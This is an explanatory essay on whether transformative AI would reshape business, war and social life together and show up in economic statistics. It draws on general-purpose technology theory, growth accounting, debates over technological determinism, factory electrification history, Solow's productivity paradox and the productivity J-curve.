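# Would transformative AI change business, national security and social life together, and would the economy show it?

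## What do "general-purpose" and "transformative" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The term came into use in the 2010s. Economists already had an older and less dramatic one, general-purpose technology, for inventions such as steam power, electricity and the computer, which found their way into most industries and went on improving for decades. (Economists shorten this to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models.)

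People who think about AI's future often make a two-step argument. A technology broad enough to be called "transformative" would change how firms work, how states fight and how people live with one another, because all three draw on it. And a change that large ought to show up in output, productivity and employment. So anyone who expects transformative AI, and also expects the economy to carry on much as before, has to explain why, though there may well be a good explanation. But a lot depends on what "transformative" means, because people have used "transform" for everything from new software in banks to a change on the scale of the invention of farming.

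### General-purpose technologies

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper. They observed that eras of growth seemed to depend on a handful of technologies, which did more than make some input cheaper. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe the mechanism as a feedback loop between the industry that makes the technology and the industries that use it. A better computer chip makes it worthwhile for a hospital to develop a new records system. Hospitals then buy more chips, which gives the chipmaker the money and a reason to improve the next one. This loop works against the diminishing returns that research usually faces.

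Hence the three marks of a general-purpose technology: wide use, continual improvement, and further inventions in the fields that use it.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, a study of how broad technologies change armed forces, separate two aspects of wide use, the range of industries that use a technology and the variety of things it does. The screw is used in an enormous range of industries, but only to fasten one object to another, so it isn't a general-purpose technology. Electricity clearly qualifies, because the electrical inventions of the 1870s and 1880s found uses in lighting, communications, transport and machinery, the equipment kept getting better, and factory owners who had bought electric motors eventually redesigned their factories around them.

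The aircraft engine is harder to classify. It kept improving, and it made other military innovations such as strategic bombing possible, but according to Ding and Dafoe it has few kinds of use. They point out that people speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army but have no equivalent word for aircraft engines. They also concede that the boundary is fuzzy, and that the economist Vernon Ruttan did count aircraft as a general-purpose technology. A standard list of such technologies gives his view some support. The list, which Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) adapt in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, includes the railway, the motor vehicle and the three-masted sailing ship, which also mostly carry things from place to place. Presumably they are on the list because of the inventions that followed them. Merchants developed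 the joint-stock company, for example, to pay for long voyages.

Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a general-purpose technology for the sake of analysis, but they say it could instead be an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, one aspect of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) also doubt the label, because a technology can be very influential without fitting the definition. The classification matters because, if AI continues earlier advances in computing, the growth rates of recent decades already include the effects of those advances, and AI might have to contribute a great deal just to keep growth at its current rate.

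### Measuring an economy

Saying what such a technology does to an economy takes a few standard measures, and a toy country is enough to show them.

The country has 100 adults. Sixty have jobs and two more are looking for one, so the labour-force participation rate (the share of adults who are working or looking for work) is 62%. The sixty each work 1,500 hours a year, or 90,000 hours in total, and produce goods and services worth $5.4 million, which is the country's gross domestic product (GDP). GDP divided by hours worked is labour productivity, here $60 an hour. Workers receive $3.24 million of the GDP as pay and benefits, so the labour share is 60%. The other 40% goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software.

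Next year the money value of output rises by 5%, but prices rise by 2%, so real GDP, which corrects for price changes, grows by about 3%. Hours worked rise by 1%, so labour productivity grows by about 2%. Suppose the stock of capital grew by 4%. Growth accounting divides the 3% among its sources by weighting each input by its share of income:

growth of real GDP = (labour share × growth of hours) + (capital share × growth of capital) + growth of total factor productivity

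Labour contributes 0.6 × 1%, or 0.6 points, and capital contributes 0.4 × 4%, or 1.6 points. The remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. Economists often read this growth as technical progress, though nobody observes it directly. Baily and colleagues quote the economist Moses Abramovitz, who called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

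The toy country's labour productivity grew by 2%, but 1.2 points of that came from more capital per hour worked and only 0.8 from TFP. So a country can raise output per hour by building many data centres, even if TFP doesn't improve. Labour productivity and participation can also change while real GDP doesn't. If software let 57 people produce what 60 used to, and the other three gave up looking for work, real GDP would stay the same, but labour productivity would rise by 5% and participation would fall to 59%.

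### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Baily and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve sort inventions by how long they keep productivity growing.

The light bulb is their example of a one-time gain. As workplaces installed electric light, people saw better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour rose. Once every workplace had light bulbs, the direct gain was complete. Productivity stayed higher than it would have been, but it went back to growing at its old rate.

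The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, represents general-purpose technologies. It led to a series of inventions, each with a gain like the light bulb's, and because those gains overlapped, growth stayed high for longer. The microscope represents what the economists call an invention in the method of invention, a tool that makes research itself cheaper or better. Other examples are the printing press, the DNA sequencer and the corporate laboratory. Since new ideas contribute to all later growth, such a tool can raise the growth rate for a very long time.

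A level effect makes the economy larger once, while a growth effect makes it grow faster for as long as the effect lasts. If an economy that would otherwise grow at 2.5% a year grew at 3.5% for 25 years, it would end up about 27% larger than it would have been (1.035^25 / 1.025^25 ≈ 1.27). Over those 25 years, an invention that raised growth to 3.5% for good would produce the same growth as one that delivered a 27% gain, spread evenly over the period, and then stopped.

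| Size of the economy (start = 100) | No new invention | Level effect: 27% gain over 25 years | Growth effect: 3.5% a year throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 25 years | 185 | 236 | 236 |
| After 50 years | 344 | 438 | 558 |

The two inventions produce identical GDP figures for the first 25 years and different ones after that. So a few years of good or disappointing growth cannot show whether AI is a light bulb or a dynamo. The case has to rest on other evidence, such as what the technology is like and what people do with it.

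On that evidence, Baily and colleagues concluded in 2025 that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, is both a dynamo and a microscope. The case for continual improvement was the clearest, because the cost of training a model of a given size had been halving about every eight months. The next clearest was the case for further inventions, which included chat interfaces, links to robots and programs that pursue goals on their own. Wide adoption was the hardest to show, because few firms other than large corporations had adopted generative AI.

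The 2025 evidence seems weaker for the microscope half of the verdict, that AI speeds up research. Scientists made about seven times as many requests to Anthropic's Claude model as their share of the workforce would suggest, but scientific discovery tasks made up only 0.9% of all requests. Early versions of the paper also cited a study that reported much faster discovery of new materials, but later versions dropped the citation after the researcher's own institution questioned the work. Most of the remaining evidence showed what AI could do for research, and little of it measured how much faster research was going.

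Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, keep the classification and expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, with a wide range of plausible sizes and dates. In their account of AI in 2026, models have matched people on one benchmark test after another, and programmers can hand whole tasks to agents that read and change files on their own. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13% did so daily, and about 17% of US firms were using it in March 2026. (The consulting firm McKinsey puts the share of firms at 88%, but its survey leans heavily towards large corporations.)

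According to the update, machine learning and other digital technologies helped produce the recent productivity trend, and their contribution may now be fading. Generative AI would have to match that contribution before growth rose above the trend. It could therefore be a general-purpose technology, as the dynamo was, and still leave growth near its recent rate.

### Transformative AI

"Transformative" usually means a bigger change than "general-purpose". In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) expects general-purpose technologies to bring broad changes that unfold gradually. If AI eventually replaced human labour in most domains, he argues, the closest precedents would be the industrial revolution and the Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming.

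The most influential definition uses the same comparison. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a short version and a long one. In the short version, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The long version lists three kinds of system, any of which would count:

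- AI able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

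Only the test about jobs and wages is purely a test of what AI can do. The other two also depend on the historical outcome. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the long version would quite likely meet the short one, but added that neither strictly implies the other.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this and similar definitions too vague and proposed three levels. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Plain transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a broad rise in productivity would be a key sign of it. Radically transformative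 AI would change life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Karnofsky's "transformative" means the same as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative", and their middle level is roughly what economists mean by a general-purpose technology. Two people can agree that AI will be "transformative" but should expect quite different GDP figures if one is thinking of electricity and the other is thinking of the end of most human work.

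Other definitions include a threshold for GDP growth. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) reports one that requires real output to grow by at least 30% a year, around ten times the average of the industrial age. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Under this definition, the claim that transformative AI would change the economy is true by definition and tells us nothing about AI. The dispute is then over whether such AI will ever exist.

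A definition by capability leaves the economic question open. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention two such definitions, AI that could do everything a remote worker does and the investor Vinod Khosla's standard of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. A GDP forecast based on either one also requires assumptions about cost, how quickly firms adopt the systems, and how much the remaining tasks hold back everything else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people performed in 1800. Yet growth over that period averaged only about 3% a year. The effect on growth therefore depends heavily on how fast automation happens, since automating most existing work over two centuries is compatible with ordinary growth.

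Arguments about transformative AI go wrong when they change definitions halfway. Suppose someone predicts that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035. A critic replies that this is transformative AI, that transformative AI means 30% growth, and that the forecaster must therefore expect 30% growth. The critic has treated a claim about what AI can do as a claim about its economic effects, without showing how one leads to the other. A forecaster can just as easily make the reverse mistake by predicting a new industrial revolution and then, when asked about GDP, defending only a claim about what the software can do.

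Karnofsky's short definition falls somewhere between the two. It concerns outcomes but names no growth rate, and its benchmark is of limited help. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) finds that the essence of the first industrial revolution was a new method of invention rather than rapid short-run productivity growth. Even good economic statistics from its early decades might have shown nothing remarkable.

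## Why would one technology change business, war and social life together?

Whatever good statistics from the 1790s would have shown, steam power eventually changed Britain's factories, its navy and its family life. A historian could tell these as three separate stories. People who expect a broad technology to change business, war and social life together see one story with a common cause, and their argument goes roughly like this:

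1. The technology lowers the cost of something important that firms, armed forces and households all use for many purposes.
2. People in each domain reorganise what they do around the cheaper input.
3. Changes in one domain cause further changes in the others.
4. So the technology eventually changes all three.

Premise 1 includes the words "important" and "for many purposes" to rule out things like the screw. Cheaper screws wouldn't give anyone much reason to live or work differently, but cheaper energy, transport or information might. Dafoe notes in *AI Governance*, an overview of that field, that most general-purpose technologies have involved one of these three.

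AI is an information technology. People need information to produce things, coordinate, bargain, hold governments to account and repress dissidents, so a technology that improves it has uses almost everywhere. One of Dafoe's examples is software that turns video of a public square into a record of who was where, when, and what they were doing. A shop could use this record to study its customers, an army to find a target, and a government to learn who attended a protest. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likewise compares AI to the combustion engine and electricity rather than to any particular weapon.

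Premise 2 concerns reorganisation because buying a new technology is rarely enough to get its full benefit. An office that gives its staff AI and changes nothing else gets the same reports a little sooner. If it reorganises, it may no longer need a reports department, which would change people's jobs, managers and commutes. Dafoe expects general-purpose technologies to disrupt social and political relations because many of those relations depend on the old ways of doing things.

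The links in premise 3 run in several directions. A country with twice the output can pay for twice the army at the same tax rates. When and where people work affects when families eat together and who looks after the children. Governments that fear war pay for research, some of which has civilian uses, and have a reason to copy other countries' inventions. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Adoption can also slow down when workers and firms that expect to lose from a technology resist it or ask politicians for protection.

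If premises 1 and 2 hold for every domain, the conclusion follows without premise 3. Premise 3 adds that a domain with little direct use for the technology can still change because the other domains have changed.

### Together, but not at the same time

"Together" here means from a common cause, not at the same moment. The changes Garfinkel finds in the history of electricity and the digital computer were typically gradual and staggered, because each use faced its own obstacles. For example, a factory owner may wait until the old machines wear out, a general until officers have trained with the new equipment, and a family until a washing machine costs less than a month's wages. Garfinkel lists economic, military and political changes rather than changes in social life generally, so his history supports the social part of the argument a little less directly.

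A technology could also alter relations between states before it has much effect on weapons or GDP. Dafoe points out that governments may act aggressively because they anticipate the rise or fall of countries, or a scramble for new strategic resources.

Garfinkel compares the replacement of human labour by AI in most domains to the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. If that happened, premise 1 would be hard to deny, since firms, armies and households use human labour for nearly everything they do. But the direction of change might differ from that of the recent past. According to Dafoe, the past two centuries were on balance good for workers and for liberal institutions, arguably because the new factories and armies needed human labour. A technology that replaced workers could end that arrangement. Dafoe also expects the political and economic effects of AI to come faster than those of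 most earlier general-purpose technologies.

### Hand-mills and stirrups

Scholars have long debated such claims, usually under the name "technological determinism", the view that a society's technology determines its social and political form. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to one remark by Karl Marx.

Marx wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. He reasoned that when people acquire new means of production, they change how they earn a living, and with that they change all their social relations. His example was cloth. Spinners and weavers had mostly been peasants, and until recently a single family had done both jobs. With machines, the spinner could live in England and the weaver in the East Indies. This change in production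 altered households and world trade, much as premise 3 would predict.

The line about the mills seems to be bad history. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills. They preferred central water-mills, where they could collect dues more easily, so to some extent they chose which kind of mill people used.

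MacKenzie also doubts that Marx was much of a technological determinist, because in *Capital* Marx argued that social relations shaped the machinery of large-scale industry, rather than the reverse. MacKenzie separates the claim that technical change causes social change from the claim that technical change has no social causes of its own. The argument about AI relies on a version of the first claim but not on the second. Premise 3 contradicts the second, since governments preparing for war help decide what researchers work on.

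The most famous modern case is the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that this small invention had led to feudalism. Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* sets out White's reasoning. In the 730s the Frankish ruler Charles Martel realised that stirrups would brace a rider, letting him strike much harder with a lance, so he shifted his army from infantry towards cavalry. Warhorses were expensive, so he gave his warriors land on which to raise them in return for military service. This exchange became feudalism, and his successors spread it across much of Europe over the next two generations.

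Historians soon criticized White's argument. In 1963 Rodney Hilton and Peter Sawyer published a joint review, "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough", in which Sawyer criticized White's account of the stirrup and Hilton his account of the plough. Hemming thinks the decisive evidence came only in 1970, in articles by Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach. Together, these critics and later researchers found problems with nearly every step of White's argument.

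The dates in the stirrup argument were wrong. Walton (2022) writes in *Stirrup Thesis* that the Franks widely adopted stirrups only well after Charles Martel's victory at Tours in 732, where Arab sources describe the Franks fighting on foot. Charging with the lance became common in Europe only in the twelfth century. The stirrup also did not have the same effect elsewhere. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but still fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066.

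Even the stirrup's physical effect was weaker than White supposed. When researchers reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns, they found that it held a rider firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the force riders could deliver. Stirrups added less than 30%, while the better saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy of the blow. Walton finds it odd that the small improvement would cause a social revolution when the large one didn't. He prefers the historian Stephen Morillo's explanation that cavalry became important because rulers of the time had little capacity to recruit and train good infantry.

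White's argument was much riskier than the one about general-purpose technologies, because the stirrup had only one use. It had to change war first, and then change land ownership and the social order through a chain of further effects. So the critics' evidence is mostly a reason to distrust long chains of the kind premise 3 allows, and it has less bearing on a technology like AI that firms, soldiers and families all use directly. The stirrup story is also a warning about how attractive such stories are. Hemming found that a 2021 edition of a well-respected textbook still told it almost as White had.

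White was inconsistent in the same book. He wrote that a new technology "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter", but elsewhere he called some consequences inevitable. In a 1973 address, he said that historians could not give specific answers about the technologies of his own day but could suggest questions that analysts tended to overlook.

### What survives of technological determinism

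The economist Robert Heilbroner offered a more careful defence in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He first asked whether technologies have to arrive in a particular order, and thought they roughly do, because each depends on earlier knowledge and skills. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required metalworkers who could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit.

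He then identified two ways a technology could impose a pattern on society. The first is through the kind of workers it requires. Craftsmen with hand tools could work at home and choose their hours, while steam-powered machinery required people to come to the factory and keep to its timetable. The second is through the supervision it requires, since a large plant needs much more coordination than a workshop with one master and a few men.

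Heilbroner qualified this in several ways. The Soviet Union had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, so Marx would have been more accurate to say that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, but Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Societies also influence which technologies succeed. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France and England but failed there and succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner settled on what William James had called "soft determinism", holding that technology and society shape each other.

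His conclusion is narrower than the argument about AI, because he asked only about the organisation of production and set aside war, social attitudes and daily life. His work gives good support to the claim about business, and some support to the claim about social life insofar as people spend much of their lives at work.

Competition can extend the argument to war. People can decline to go through White's open door, but this is harder when their rivals have gone through it. A firm that refuses a cheaper method may lose its customers, and a state that refuses a better weapon may lose a war. Households face less of this pressure, since a family can keep cooking in the old way even if its neighbors change. The argument is therefore probably weakest for social life, where much of the pressure comes indirectly, through jobs and prices.

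This leaves a fairly modest kind of determinism. A technology makes some arrangements easier than others, and competition pushes people towards the easier ones, but the technology leaves a great deal undecided. In 1967 Heilbroner was confident that the computer would bring more technicians and bureaucrats, but he would not predict whether they would work for capitalists or commissars. Someone could likewise be confident that AI will change business, war and social life without knowing who will gain from it.

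### Nuclear weapons and the contraceptive pill

If every important technology changed business, war and social life together, a technology's breadth would make no difference, and the argument would not need premise 1. One way to check is to see whether important narrow technologies also changed all three.

Nuclear weapons changed security far more than they changed business or social life. Trevor Dupuy, a military historian, was generally sceptical that technology by itself decides the outcome of wars, but he thought nuclear weapons might be the one innovation in history that could change warfare and the balance of power on its own, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*. They had some influence on social life through fear and protest. But shops, farms and offices had no use for them, and most people's working days were much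 the same after 1945 as they would have been without them. Nuclear physics might have had broader effects through cheap electricity, but that didn't happen. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) includes nuclear power, which never became "too cheap to meter", among the technologies that disappointed people.

The contraceptive pill, which US regulators approved in 1960, mainly affected family and work. Women could decide with more confidence whether and when to have children, which made it easier to plan a long education or a career. Firms could hire from a larger pool of trained women, but armies had much less reason to reorganise.

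A technology can be very important in one domain without changing all three, and the links in premise 3 often carry only part of the effect from one domain to another. If AI transformed computer programming, for example, it wouldn't follow that it would transform war or family life. The case that AI would change all three has to rest on the variety of things it can do, not just the size of its effect in one domain.

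Some people doubt that AI has a wide enough variety of uses. In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, doubts that AI will match electricity, which provided everything from lighting and refrigerators to television and computers. According to the article, moving from life offline to the mobile internet was a much bigger change for most consumers than moving from Google searches to AI prompts. AI alone also cannot grow food, build roads or fix plumbing.

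The comparison with search already looks dated, now that programmers hand whole tasks to AI agents. The point about plumbing is stronger, because a technology that makes only on-screen work cheap has narrower uses than electricity did, at least until robots improve. But software can help with much of the planning, writing and deciding that firms, armies and households all do, so the objection limits premise 1 more than it refutes it.

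If AI had changed offices by some date but had hardly changed armies or families, that wouldn't refute the argument, which has no timetable. Dafoe observes that the first versions of a general-purpose technology may look harmless and not very useful, like a cumbersome printing press, a slow prototype railway or a huge computer that is hard to program. Someone who looked at electricity only in its early years could have concluded that it was irrelevant to armies, which later depended on it for communications.

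The argument predicts change without giving a date, which risks making it impossible to disprove, but some observations would count against it. If AI had been cheap and reliable for decades and most armies had used it widely, yet their organisation, tactics and balance of power had not changed, premise 2 would be false for war. If AI turned out to be useful mainly for code and advertising, whatever its price, premise 1 would be false. A year or two of little change in one domain is weaker evidence, though it becomes stronger as adoption spreads.

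### Why the economy should show it

Economic output is partly a sum over these domains. GDP includes what firms sell to households, what they invest, and what governments spend on defence. It leaves out unpaid housework and friendship, but a technology that changed nearly everything else should presumably change the total. This gives the second step of the argument, which is easiest to see as four statements:

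- (A) AI is broadly transformative.
- (B) Its main effects have arrived.
- (C) The statistics capture those effects.
- (D) Output, productivity and employment look ordinary.

It's easy to believe any three of these claims, but someone who believes all four has to explain how they fit together. The four contradict one another only under an assumption that people rarely state, which is that large changes in many parts of the economy add up to a large change in the total, with nothing else cancelling it.

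The tension also depends on what "transformative" means in (A). *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, points out that no earlier game-changing technology pushed growth above about 3% a year. Ordinary growth figures would therefore not be very surprising if AI is like electricity, but they would be surprising if it had replaced most human labour.

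Productivity growth that looks ordinary can also hide large differences in output. In 2017 the US Congressional Budget Office lowered its ten-year forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 1.5%. Few people would notice the difference in any one year, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that it would make annual GDP almost $600 billion lower after ten years.

"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox", written in 2017, is the closest precedent for this puzzle. AI had recently approached or passed human accuracy at labelling photographs and recognising speech, and technology executives were predicting an age of abundance. Yet US labour productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, compared with 2.8% from 1995 to 2004. Growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries studied.

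Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that optimism about the future is compatible with disappointment about the past, and that both are to be expected while an economy reorganises around a new technology. They thought it premature to conclude that the hopes for AI were false.

There are five main ways to keep both (A) and (D), and a hospital example shows how they differ. Suppose a hospital adopts AI that writes doctors' notes and reads scans. The software works well, but the hospital's measured output per hour hardly changes.

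| Way out | What happened in the hospital | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Managers bought the software but kept the old rotas, forms and appointment system, so most of the benefit is still to come. | (B) |
| Small cost shares | Notes and scans became almost free, but they were only 4% of the hospital's costs. | That the changes add up to a large total |
| Bottlenecks | Scan results arrive in seconds, and patients still wait months for a surgeon. | That the changes add up to a large total |
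| Mismeasurement | Doctors catch more cancers early, but statisticians count treatments and miss the improvement in quality. | (C) |
| Offsetting trends | Staff work faster, but the patients are older and sicker than they used to be and need more care. | That nothing else cancels the gain |

Delay is the explanation with the most historical support. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) argues that steam, electricity and computing all took time to have their full effects because they required broad reorganisation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also favoured this explanation. They connected it with mismeasurement, because new procedures and skills are a kind of investment that official figures may miss. They warned that some statistics could even have the wrong sign as a result.

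They also considered the explanation that a few firms capture the gains while others waste effort competing for them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. In the table, this is closest to an offsetting trend, except that the same technology causes both the gain and the loss.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations. Small cost shares and bottlenecks could hold growth down for as long as they last, and mismeasurement could hide gains indefinitely. A delay should end, so anyone who relies on that explanation should expect the figures to change eventually and be able to say roughly when.

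## How does a broad technology change business, and why does productivity lag?

Electricity is the usual example of a productivity delay that ended. American factories began using electric motors in 1883. In 1900, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s. "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, made the example famous and used it to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

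### Shafts, belts and motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used the engineering journals of the period to work out what happened inside the factories. In most steam-powered plants, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a room or even the whole factory.

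The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before. Many large plants had no reason to switch, because steam was still cheaper for them.

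In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off one department without stopping the others, and they typically used 20 to 25% less coal. The shafts could also point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very hard to power with belts from a central engine.

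Finally, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s had advised against this for all but the largest machines, partly because the separate motors needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one. But separate motors eliminated the shafts, so managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, move one without disturbing the rest, and run cranes overhead.

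Electric motors benefited factories mainly by raising output rather than by making power cheaper. Driving the machinery accounted for perhaps 5% of the cost of a typical product, so even free power would have made little difference. But the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' experience in 1901, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. Some of Devine's sources sold electrical equipment, so their figures may be too high. However, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, who was a customer, said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power.

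The productivity figures for American manufacturing changed much later:

| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about to overtake steam, or just ahead | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1919 and 1929 manufacturers produced 64% more while using 5% fewer hours of labour. Much else changed in American industry after the First World War, and Devine claims only that the figures are consistent with what the engineers reported. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, go further and attribute the surge to a new kind of factory built around electricity, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. The last column gives them some support, since output per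 unit of capital rose by half in ten years after falling for forty.

Factories were slow to change partly because early electric motors were small and power from the young utilities was expensive. Habit and existing buildings also slowed the change. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn line shafts until 1962.

This history weakens the argument that a technology will have little effect if it affects only a small share of costs. A forecaster in 1890 who multiplied power's share of costs by the likely fall in its price would have predicted almost no gain. That forecast would have been about right for the factories that only replaced their engines, but badly wrong for the ones that reorganised.

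### Solow's paradox

Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to compare electricity with steam and information technology. Steam was slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. It added about 0.2 points a year from 1830 to 1850 and peaked at about 0.4 points from 1850 to 1870, a period that began about eighty years after the patent. In the United States, electricity added roughly half a point a year from 1899 to 1919 and about one point a year in the 1920s.

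Information technology was already adding 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points a year to American growth in the two decades before 1995, more than steam ever added in Britain. Crafts therefore suggested that the real paradox was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon.

Robert Solow, who developed growth accounting in the 1950s, described the original productivity paradox in 1987. He observed that a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth, and that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (cited in Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018, *The Productivity J-Curve*).

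About eight years later, the statistics changed. US labour productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, and information technology contributed about 1.5 percentage points of that. Its contribution fell by more than half in the slowdown that followed.

So the delay ended, as it had for electricity, but the faster growth lasted only about nine years. A forecaster who said in 1987 that computers would eventually raise productivity growth would have been right, but so far they have not raised it permanently.

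In a later paper, David offered further evidence against sceptics who have argued that electrification and computerisation have little in common. He also argued that the competing explanations of the computer paradox are compatible, because switching to a new general-purpose technology is likely to produce several of the effects they describe at once.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson combined two of these explanations, delay and mismeasurement. When a firm buys a computer, statisticians record an investment. The firm also builds lasting assets, which economists call intangible capital, when its staff spend a year designing new procedures, retraining colleagues and teaching customers to order online. But statisticians mostly record the wages for this work and no output.

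Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and each makes one unit of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off their usual work for three years to redesign its procedures around AI, forgoing 30 units of output. The finished procedures never wear out and yield 3 units a year, a 10% return on the output forgone.

| | Goods made | Procedures built (unrecorded) | TFP as recorded | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
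| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 a year | 90 | 100 |
| Year 4 onwards | 103 | 0 | 103 | 100 |

Recorded TFP falls by 10% in year 1 and rises by 14% in year 4, but both changes are measurement errors. In the first three years the firm still produced 100 units, but ten of them were procedures, which weren't counted as output. From year 4, the extra 3 units are an ordinary return on that unrecorded asset. If AI also made the firm more efficient, that gain would be additional. On a graph, recorded productivity dips below true productivity and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

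For growth rates, the formula in the paper comes to roughly this:

true TFP growth − recorded TFP growth = hidden investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose recorded AI investment is 1% of output, and firms make three dollars of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar. If investment is growing by 30% a year and the stock of AI capital by 10%, the statistics understate TFP growth by 3 × 0.01 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.6 points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock grows by 15%, the statistics overstate TFP growth by 0.3 points. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms keep making unrecorded investments.

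Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the value of procedures and skills that firms don't record as assets. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets cost, these may account for some of the difference. The researchers found that each dollar of research and development capital was associated with about $1.90 to $3 of market value, depending on the statistical method. Earlier work had estimated as much as $12 for each dollar of computers, with a wide margin of error.

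With these corrections, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software was the main reason, and computer hardware mattered less.

These are large corrections to the level of productivity, but they explain little of the slowdown after 2004. The gap between measured and corrected productivity widened by about 4% in thirteen years, or 0.3 points a year, while annual labour productivity growth fell by 1.5 points. Hidden investment could therefore account for at most a fifth of the fall. The true share is probably smaller, because the gap had already reached 11.3% by 2004 and so must have been widening before then too.

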